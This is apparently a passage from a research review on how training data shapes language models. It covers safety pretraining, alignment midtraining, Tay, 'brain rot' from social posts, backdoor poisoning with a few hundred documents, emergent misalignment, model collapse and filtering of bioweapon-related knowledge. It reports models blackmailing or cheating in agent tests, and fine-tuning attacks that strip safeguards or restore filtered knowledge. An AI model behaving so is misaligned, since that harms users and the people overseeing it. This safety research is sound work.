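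Beyond about 10% toxic data, toxicity after steering began to rise again, though it stayed below that of the clean model. Strong steering also harmed language prediction more in the model trained with toxic data than in the clean one, which reduced overlap alone does not easily explain. In practice, though, the model trained with toxic data rarely needed such strong steering.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found a related problem with filtering. They scored web pages for harmfulness and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of those pages. After safety training, nearly all the models refused harmful requests. The researchers then trained them further on harmless mathematics problems, which is known to weaken refusals. Harmful requests then succeeded 38.8% of the time with the model pretrained on raw data and 43.8% of the time with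 the one pretrained only on the safest pages.

The remedy was to rewrite harmful material and put it in context. For instance, a page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. Adding rewritten pages lowered the success rate to 33.6%. Conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests lowered it to 25.1%, and essays explaining why such requests are wrong to 20.0%.

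Maini and colleagues also inserted a warning tag into harmful passages during pretraining. When the finished model writes an answer, a procedure called SafeBeam compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. This cut the rate to about 8%. Teaching the tag only in post-training left the rate at about 30%.

Both papers support the idea that a model must represent something before developers can steer the model away from it. The evidence from Maini and colleagues is less direct because most of their steps add moral instruction as well as exposure to harmful subjects. Only the comparison between raw and safe-only data excludes that instruction. The difference there is five points, and the safe-only model also missed factual material.

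A model also does not seem to need bad examples in their raw form. The aligned documents from Tice and colleagues often describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and rejects it. Adding them to filtered data worked at least as well as adding them to unfiltered data, and the base model made misaligned choices 4% of the time. The case for some exposure to bad examples concerns conduct, so it does not settle whether developers should remove hazardous technical knowledge, which they may not want a model to have at all.

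### When safety data should enter

Developers who include safety material in pretraining must also decide when to introduce it. Sam, Goyal and colleagues tested the timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), using the rewritten pages, refusals and tags from Maini and colleagues. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Some models got the safety material from the start, and others got it after training only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of the tokens. A fourth group trained only on safe text throughout.

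With ordinary text generation, starting at 20% or 60% produced the safest base models, and using safe text throughout produced the least safe. After the further mathematics training, starting at around 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning was generally better, though models with a delayed start were more resistant to computer-generated attack phrases. Under ordinary generation, timing made no noticeable difference to how well models resisted these attacks.

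Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may absorb safety lessons more deeply once it has a grasp of language and facts, whereas SafeBeam depends on a strong link between the tag and harmful content, which takes long training to build. They have not tested these explanations directly. Starting earlier also meant more safety material in total, so the experiment does not fully separate timing from quantity. But if only quantity mattered, starting at the beginning would have given the best result in every comparison. Starting early did not reduce general ability, and average benchmark scores were slightly higher.

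Tice and colleagues found a different pattern for documents about AI conduct. Without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the post-trained model made misaligned choices 13% of the time when it had received aligned documents throughout, 15% when it had received them only at the end and 24% when it had received them only in midtraining. These rates show no obvious trend. However, adding the documents only at the end took about a tenth as much synthetic text as including them throughout, and a developer could do this with an existing model without repeating pretraining.

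### From small models to working agents

A model that picks the better of two written options may still behave badly when given a long task and tools to carry it out. The models in Tice and colleagues' study were too weak for realistic agent tests, and their post-training left out the reinforcement learning that leading companies use to teach reasoning.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a more demanding test. Researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model, about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini, on around 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents. They trained a second copy on the misaligned documents and gave a third neither set. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics, coding and similar problems, with no safety training.

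On the multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study. In more realistic chat tests, the two models trained on extra documents scored about the same on most measures, and both matched or beat the third. The model trained on aligned documents did better on a blackmail test, while the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. In agent tests, which included impossible coding tasks that can lead a model to cheat, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

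One possible explanation is that any writing about alignment makes the subject more prominent in the model, so that later training teaches good conduct more efficiently. This would fit the strange result from Tice and colleagues. OpenAI also notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few. Whatever the reason, the drop from 45% to 9% on multiple-choice questions poorly predicts how much the same documents would improve an agent's behaviour.

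Kutasov and colleagues got better results by training Claude models on fictional stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the character and values it wants Claude to have. Just 14 million tokens of these stories significantly reduced misconduct in agent tests, even though the stories were not written around the test scenarios. A larger set that combined stories with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning.

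This conflicts with the poor results from fiction in the smaller models, but the stories, models and tests all differed. Anthropic's material probably succeeded partly because it explained the values behind good behaviour. In a separate experiment, about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptation lowered misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also gave good reasons for resisting lowered it to about 3%.

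The documents a model trains on can also affect what it learns from later training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they first trained on different descriptions of their intended behaviour.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that this influence is fragile. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a fair-allocation charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens describing the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both principles gave the same answer. When the principles later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples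 with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

The charter documents also did little to teach rules that the fine-tuning examples left out. They raised compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53% in the same large model, and from 26% to 37% in a model with 27 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. One model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its written reasoning, then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The experiments use an artificial world and most results come from a single run, but real post-training data could easily contain a few examples that conflict with a developer's aims.

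Such a change can be hard to notice in conversation. In ordinary chats, the large model that had mostly stopped following the charter still described and endorsed it about as often as the model that followed it.

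## What continued training on unreviewed web text does

A model can keep learning after its release from text that arrives faster than anyone can check it. In one early public trial, Microsoft put Tay, a chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company told users that Tay would get smarter the more they chatted with it, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Some users sent it racist and sexist messages, and Tay was soon posting similar ones, including praise for Hitler. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours.

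It is unclear how much of this was learning. Users could make Tay repeat their words, as The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016) reported, so some of the worst posts were only copies of what users had written. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay parroted users at first and later produced offensive posts of its own. It also said that it hated feminists and that it loved feminism, which looks more like mimicry than a lasting change. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability in its apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), but did not explain whether users' messages had changed the model's weights, a stored memory or only the context of each reply.

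Microsoft had built filters into Tay and tested it with varied groups of users, and some 40 million people were already using the company's Chinese chatbot, XiaoIce. Microsoft still missed the weakness that the attackers found. On 30 March, the company accidentally released Tay again during testing, and the bot posted about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

### Training on popular posts

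Tay's attackers meant to corrupt it. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether ordinary social media posts can harm a model without anyone intending it. "Brain rot" is slang for the mental dullness that people blame on trivial online content.

The researchers sorted a million public posts from Twitter (now X) in two ways. The first used engagement and length. Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and no reactions. The second used quality, with GPT-4o mini labelling clickbait, conspiracy theories and other shallow posts as junk. Its labels matched human annotators' labels 76% of the time.

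Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens. The researchers trained four models, ranging from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on these sets. They then instruction-tuned every model on the same 5,000 examples of instructions and good responses, which helps to distinguish a real loss of ability from a weaker tendency to follow instructions.

Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, declined most. As the share of junk, as defined by engagement, rose from 0% to 100%, its accuracy with step-by-step reasoning on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 72.1% to 57.2%. Its score for picking out the common words in a long text fell from 83.7 to 52.3. Its overall long-context score stayed at 89.7 as the share of junk rose from 0% to 20%, then dropped to 80.0 at 50%. Two of the Qwen models lost only about four points on the science questions.

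Junk posts selected for their low quality did less damage. Training Llama only on these posts lowered its reasoning score from 76.6 to 67.7, and replacing a fifth of them with better posts eliminated the loss.

Safety also got worse. On a test of harmful requests, Llama's risk score rose from 68.0 to 88.8 out of 100 as the share of junk posts, as defined by engagement, went from 0% to 100%. On a multiple-choice personality test about concrete situations, its psychopathy score rose from 39.7 to 75.7 and its narcissism score from 21.9 to 47.0. These personality scores deserve little weight. Training on the control posts alone had already raised Llama's psychopathy score from 2.2 to 39.7, and the larger Qwen 2.5 model's score stayed below 3 whichever posts it trained on.

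### How much of the damage came from the junk

The revised version of the study adds two comparisons, one with random posts and one with general web pages from C4, a public dataset. The table shows how Llama 3 8B scored after training on each kind of text.

| Extra training text | Science questions, with reasoning | Long-context score | Risk score (higher is worse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
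| Long posts with no reactions | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| General web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Training on general web pages lowered the reasoning score by 10.6 points, more than half the drop that popular posts caused. Much of the drop with popular posts may therefore come from continued pretraining itself rather than the junk content. The long-context results are better evidence that the posts themselves do harm, because general web pages lowered that score by less than four points and popular posts lowered it by almost 23. Random posts, the closest match here to an unselective crawl of the site, also did a good deal of harm.

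The size of the training updates also mattered. When Xing and colleagues made each update ten times larger, training on even the control posts lowered the long-context score to 40.3. With updates ten times smaller, training on popular posts lowered it only to 87.6, but the model also learned less from the new text.

Length and popularity seem to do different kinds of harm. Training on posts selected by popularity alone lowered Llama's score on the science questions by 16.6 points, compared with 10.0 for length alone. But short posts raised the risk score by 28.6 points and popular ones by only 6.4. The most common failure was answering without any reasoning, which accounted for 75% of wrong answers after training on short, popular posts and 30% after training on posts selected only for being short. Repetition does not explain the difference between junk and control, since the popular posts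 contained fewer duplicates. They were angrier and more negative, but the researchers did not test whether that caused the damage.

Attempts to repair the model only partly worked. The researchers tried up to 50,000 instruction examples and, separately, up to 2.4 million tokens of general web text. The best results still left Llama 17.3 points below the original on the science questions, 9 points below it on long contexts and 17.4 points worse on risk. The long-context score had regained more than half of its loss, but the reasoning score had barely recovered. Six rounds of critiques from GPT-4o mini brought skipped reasoning back to about its original rate, though the stronger model was supplying some of the reasoning. When Llama criticised its own answers, its error rate went up.

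The study is far from a realistic update. It used only about 1.2 million tokens, a tiny amount of text, all from one platform, while real updates would normally mix many sources. Most of the models were also small. A test on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 found a drop of about five points on the science questions when the model answered without step-by-step reasoning, but it had no control posts for comparison. The results are most relevant to a system that chooses its own inputs and favours whatever is popular, because those inputs could drift towards a single kind of text.

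### A few hundred poisoned documents

If the figures for Llama are typical, a developer can prevent much of the harm from junk by diluting it. Dilution does much less against poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to give the model a particular behaviour. This behaviour is often a backdoor, which appears only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase, so ordinary tests can easily miss it.

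In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. The team, which included Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and scattered poisoned documents at random through the data. The documents planted a harmless backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger.

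The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Reaching 0.1% would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The same pattern held when the researchers fine-tuned a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Whether this worked depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. An attacker may have many opportunities to poison the training data of a model that learns from the web. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text in a training set.

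Further training on clean text may weaken a backdoor. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model with 6.9 billion parameters a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor slowly weakened. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic post-training, and they describe earlier findings on that question as inconclusive. Teaching a model a complicated behaviour, such as misusing a tool in a particular situation, may also take many more documents than teaching it to produce gibberish.

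### Narrow lessons, broad misbehaviour

A model may also pick up bad behaviour that nobody planted. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Bad advice had the same effect on the models of Tice and colleagues.

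In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and found a stronger effect with incorrect advice. They trained GPT-4o on wrong answers about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked the car-maintenance model for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more harm than obviously absurd advice, so someone skimming the training data could miss the more harmful examples.

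To find out why this happens, the researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that became stronger after the bad training. The most influential, which they call the "toxic persona", is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally dubious characters. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced malicious answers, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed them. The likely explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and training on wrong answers strengthens a bad character because imitating it makes those answers easier to predict. The model then takes on the character's other behaviour as well.

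If so, the result should depend partly on the model before the bad training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. The misbehaviour was broad but uneven across test questions, and the original model's activations on a question helped predict how badly the later model would answer it.

Mixing in good data helps, but the amount needed varies. Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment when 25% of the health answers were wrong, whereas with code it took 75%. With 5% bad data, the toxic persona was already more active, but the model still passed every test of its behaviour. Checking activations could therefore provide an earlier warning than questioning the model. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on equal parts narrow bad advice and ordinary chat, only one of which became significantly misaligned.

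The damage was also easy to reverse. After 120 examples of secure code, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice brought it to 0.5%. In the brain rot study, by contrast, 50,000 examples were not enough to undo the damage. One plausible reason is that the insecure code had mainly changed which character the model imitated, while the posts had weakened skills the model would have to relearn.

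In most of these experiments, a language model wrote the bad data. A system that trains on web pages would also take in much human writing, and the evidence that this has the same effect is much weaker. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated harmful personas. They found fan pages about villains, angry opinion blogs and stories of domination. They then fine-tuned three models on up to 1,000 of these documents, lightly cleaned and paired with suitable prompts. The model with the highest misalignment rate gave misaligned answers 4.6% of the time and incoherent answers 32% of the time.

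The result changed when the training data was questions and answers that GPT-4o mini wrote using the same documents as inspiration. Misaligned answers reached 10.4%, with less than 10% incoherent. Questions and answers based on random documents produced only 4.0% in the same model, so the subject matters as well as the form. Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the question-and-answer format or GPT-4o mini's phrasing caused the effect. They also tested chat models on prompts and replies, which differs from continued pretraining on raw pages. Still, training a finished model on documents about villains does not seem to be enough to make it misaligned.

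### When models train on model output

The distinction between human and synthetic text is less reassuring if models write much of the new material on the web. Training on synthetic text can also narrow what a model knows, starting with rare content. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*.

Suppose one document in a thousand is about beekeeping. A model that has learned this proportion exactly writes a thousand documents to train its successor. The chance that none of them is about beekeeping is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the successor has nothing to learn the subject from, and no later generation can bring it back. If every model trains only on its predecessor's output, the chance that beekeeping has disappeared is about 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten. Common subjects last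 longer, but with enough rounds only one subject remains. Real models also make errors, which later models learn.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text and used it to generate a replacement dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Performance declined only slightly when each round included a random 10% of the original data.

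Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new text on the web does not replace old text. They trained sequences of small language models on children's stories, either replacing the old stories each round or adding new ones to them. The models got steadily worse when the stories were replaced, but their error stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated.

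A simple linear model shows why. Suppose that noise in each new dataset adds c to the squared error when a model trains on that dataset alone. With replacement, the total after n rounds is nc. With accumulation, the data from round i are only one part in i, so their noise moves the fit 1/i as far and adds c/i². The total is then:

c(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

With accumulation, the error never exceeds about 1.65c, however many rounds there are. After ten rounds it is 1.55c, compared with 10c with replacement. If the dataset grows just as quickly but drops the original data, the error is about 2.9c after ten rounds and keeps rising slowly without limit, so keeping the original data matters as well as the quantity.

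The language experiment is weaker evidence about rare human knowledge, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories. In a similar test with pictures of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but did not stop it, and details such as glasses still disappeared.

*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse can persist when real and synthetic data are combined. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), that work proves that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. This does not necessarily contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who showed that error stays within a limit, because a model can stop improving with more data without getting steadily worse.

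There is more agreement that fresh human text helps. In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026), a language model with 125 million parameters was repeatedly fine-tuned on its own output. With no real data, the diversity of its text fell almost to zero. Adding 10% real text each round, with no passages reused, prevented collapse. A much larger model might need a different share. Checking the output before training on it can also help, as in Absolute Zero.

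To keep a share of human-written text in the training data, a developer has to know which text people wrote. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that earlier collapse studies describe the decline but offer no way to tell whether an unlabelled corpus is contaminated. Shumailov and colleagues warn that new models may become harder to train without web text collected before chatbots were common, which gives an advantage to companies that already have it.

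## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data

The simplest way to keep a model from learning something is to leave it out of the training data. This matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen questions and answers, but people who have downloaded the weights can switch that screening off. They can also undo safeguards added in post-training, usually with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Removing safeguards doesn't give a model knowledge it never learned, so an attacker would still have to teach it how to alter a virus, for example.

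In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some on filtered data and others on unfiltered data. They tried to filter out "proxy" knowledge about biological weapons, meaning facts about viruses, gene editing and similar subjects that are fairly harmless in themselves but close to what an attacker would need.

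### The Deep Ignorance pipeline

The pipeline starts with a keyword blocklist. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B extracted specialist terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the target subjects, then checked whether each term suggested biological risk on its own. The researchers kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances in their labelled biology papers were in papers on the target subjects. The final list had 6,178 terms, ranging from specific ones such as "filoviruses" to general ones such as "bioinformatics".

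A document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training data. About 92% of documents pass this plain text search. The rest go to a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents to recognise the target subjects. It splits long documents into pieces and gives each piece a score between 0 and 1. If any piece scores above 0.0105, the pipeline removes the whole document. The threshold is low enough that even weak signs of a target subject lead to removal.

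The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents. The "weak" filter also used only the blocklist in the main stage of pretraining, but it added the classifier in midtraining, which reduced the share of documents removed there from 9.36% to 4.96%. Building the classifier and filtering all the data with both the blocklist and the classifier took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

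### Rare documents and false alarms

Hazardous documents are so rare that even an accurate filter removes mostly harmless text. Suppose 1,000 documents in a million are hazardous. A filter with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would remove 950 of them, along with 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless documents. Only about 9% of the documents it removed would be hazardous.

A second classifier could check the 10,940 flagged documents before the developer deletes any. Suppose it correctly flags 95% of the hazardous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. Its false-positive rate is higher than the first classifier's because it checks only the harmless documents that look most like hazardous ones.

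| | One filter | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents removed | 950 | 902 |
| Hazardous documents missed | 50 | 98 |
| Harmless documents removed | 9,990 | 999 |
| Hazardous share of what is removed | 9% | 47% |

The second stage keeps about 9,000 harmless documents that the first stage flagged, but it also lets through 48 more hazardous ones. A developer can reduce the misses by making the first stage more sensitive. If the first stage has 99% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, the two stages together miss about 60 hazardous documents and remove 4,995 harmless ones. The single filter missed nearly the same number of hazardous documents but removed twice as many harmless ones.

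O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist caught 98% of the target documents in tests, and between 44% and 58% of the documents it flagged were on target, depending on the test set. However, over a third of the test documents concerned the target subjects, a far higher share than on the web, so the blocklist would probably be less precise on web data. A version of the pipeline that raised the classifier's threshold to 0.5 gives a better indication. It removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents. If the classifier was right about those, only about one in nine of the documents removed by the blocklist alone was on target, which is close to the worked example.

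A second stage also has to cope with real web pages, and in one experiment at Anthropic it apparently did not. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers' most accurate classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, but it was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they tried using it to check documents that a much smaller classifier had flagged. The resulting model answered hazardous questions slightly more accurately than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that the documents they had used to compare the classifiers, which Claude had written, were too unlike real pages.

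The small classifier worked better alone, lowering the model's accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8% with no significant loss in science, code or prose. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's margin over chance. The unfiltered model was weak on these questions, which left little room for a larger effect.

### How much the filters prevented

O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates how likely each answer is separately, without seeing the other options. Guessing would score about 25% on either version. The last column of the table averages four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

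| Filter | Hazardous knowledge, options shown | Hazardous knowledge, options rated separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

When the options were rated separately, the strong filter brought the score down to chance. General ability barely changed. The apparent gain with the weak filter comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it may be noise.

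The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on scientific papers about the target subjects. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times what the best post-training safeguards withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge either, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes hazardous text.

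Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate, though, that a 10,000-step attack costs less than $100 in computing time if the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect the data to be harder to obtain, since even the relatively harmless WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Someone collecting truly dangerous material would also need the expertise to recognise it.

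Maiwald and colleagues tested a case in which the attacker does have the data. They trained models that predict protein sequences, leaving out proteins from viruses. The filtered models did worse than unfiltered ones on viral proteins, especially at larger sizes, and about as well on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored nearly all the lost performance, for about $80 with the largest model. This matters in practice because the developers of two well-known biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, rely on the same safeguard. How well filtering holds up seems to depend heavily on how hard the removed material is to find elsewhere.

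### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Removing whole documents discards harmless text when only one paragraph is hazardous. It also misses hazardous fragments in documents that pass the filter, and models can learn from them. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from phrases scattered through English pages.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. Their classifier reads the words on both sides of each token, because "virus" means one thing in a medical article and another in an article about computer security. An article on indoor farming that mentions salmonella would stay in the corpus and lose only the medical words. The training loss for a document becomes:

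loss = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gives to token xₜ after reading the tokens before it, and mₜ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. The model is therefore not trained to predict flagged tokens. Loss masking, the milder version, still lets the model read them as context for later words. Removal, the stricter version, replaces them with a blank placeholder, which hides the information but makes the surrounding text less coherent.

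The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve biology. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering. For their largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, they calculated that an unfiltered model would need about a thirtieth of the full amount of computation to predict medical text as badly as a model trained with document filtering, and about a seven-thousandth to do as badly as one trained with token removal. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size.

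The figure of 7,000 applies to learning from filtered data and greatly overstates how hard an attack is. In Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning attacks, undoing token removal took nearly nine times as much medical text as undoing document filtering. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports an advantage of about two times for a one-billion-parameter model.

Glarou and Jaggi got a larger effect by using some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text, taking one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. In a model with one billion parameters, undoing this took 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing document filtering alone. That was still only about two million tokens, roughly the length of 16 novels. On medical exam questions, the advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of a longer fine-tuning attack.

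### Why facts are easier to filter than attitudes

These results seem to conflict with those of Maini and colleagues, who found that a model trained on only the safest pages was easier to push into harmful answers than one trained on raw data. O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on models from that project and found that the filtered ones were not consistently more resistant. In work by Tice and colleagues, filtering out writing about AI also helped the finished models much less than the base models.

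O'Brien and colleagues suggest that how well filtering works depends on what it is meant to prevent. A precise fact, such as which mutation lets a virus spread through the air, appears in few documents, and a model that sees none of them cannot easily learn it another way. A tendency to be abusive or to go along with harmful requests requires no precise information, so a model can learn it from almost anywhere in its training data. The model may even need some bad examples to learn what to avoid.

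Rathi and Radford's refusal experiment fits this explanation. They trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. After token removal, a model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more of the ordinary ones. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health ones. The researchers think the token-filtered model only had to detect words it had never been trained to predict. This method would not work for toxicity, since nearly every word in an insult also appears in harmless text. It also allows only coarse distinctions, as the filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease.

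Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that filtering gives more durable protection when it removes a whole field of science or engineering than when it removes a niche topic. This is probably because the rest of the field helps a model to infer or quickly relearn a missing topic, as in the Paris experiment. Developers therefore face a trade-off, because removing a whole field also does the most harm to legitimate users.

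### The cost to legitimate users

Dual-use knowledge can be used for both good and harm. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may need the same paper on how a virus enters human cells. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that hazardous and benign science share vocabulary, concepts and causal explanations, so keywords cannot separate them. Cybersecurity has the same problem because defenders need to understand attacks.

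A filtered model may also give a legitimate user a wrong answer instead of indicating that it lacks the information. One of Rathi and Radford's models, trained on data with medical content filtered out, described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Another gave a coherent but false answer about dry lips that a worried reader could easily believe.

Filters also make mistakes on ordinary text. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of filters that developers use on pretraining data, found that one filter flagged a sentence of practical advice about a health condition. A reviewer objected that removing it would deprive people with the condition of useful information. Yet the filters let through an advertisement for cannabis sweets. The choice of what to filter can also be political. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the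 same methods let a government or company suppress whatever it dislikes. Someone who filters or manipulates public data can also influence other developers' models without those developers knowing.

Several methods can reduce these drawbacks. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer a filtered model to the public and a fully trained one to trusted users. The company could make the second model by adding the missing material to the filtered one later, instead of training from scratch. *Mark, Don't Erase* proposes leaving hazardous sentences in the data but putting a special marker in front of them, so that the model can learn which subjects call for a refusal. Marking preserves more scientific knowledge than filtering, but it loses filtering's main advantage for open-weight models, because the dangerous knowledge stays in the weights, where an attacker could extract it.

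Developers could more easily agree to filter out material with no legitimate use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends shared filters for content such as bioweapon protocols, on the grounds that no developer benefits from having it in training data.

### What developers report doing

Leading developers say they filter their training data, but they publish few details. In a public summary of training content for the EU's AI Act, OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than ten trillion tokens of text, "curated and filtered for quality and safety". Anthropic reports using several cleaning and filtering methods for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including removing duplicates and classifying documents. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content, but leaves filters that detect other specific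 harms to future models. O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that no frontier developer had said precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that for gpt-oss, the open-weight models OpenAI released that year, the company reused its weapons-related filters from GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's own tests as evidence that this filtering was ineffective. Halving a dataset is much weaker than removing a subject, because a model can still learn a good deal from the remaining half.

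OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model did not reach the company's "High" level of biological or chemical risk, even after OpenAI's staff fine-tuned it as an attacker might. That result reflects the model's overall ability, so it does not show that filtering the training data kept the model below that level. A more capable model trained with the same filter could well reach it.

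Anthropic also depends on controlling who can use its strongest models. The company judged that Claude Mythos 5.1, despite any filtering of its training data, could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It limits direct access to vetted people and organisations, and offers the general public Claude Fable 5.1, which has extra biological safeguards. Developers of open-weight models cannot restrict access this way once the weights are public.

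### When the missing knowledge is in the context

Filtering controls what a model learns in training, but a search tool can later supply the information that was filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Models saw only the question in the closed-book version, while the open-book version added the abstract, which contained the answer. The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well on the open-book version.

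Circuit breaking worked better here because it disrupts how a model processes hazardous text, wherever that text comes from. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking often failed to give the answer even when given the abstract. But every defence failed when the researchers fine-tuned the model and then gave it the abstract, which anyone who has downloaded the weights can do.

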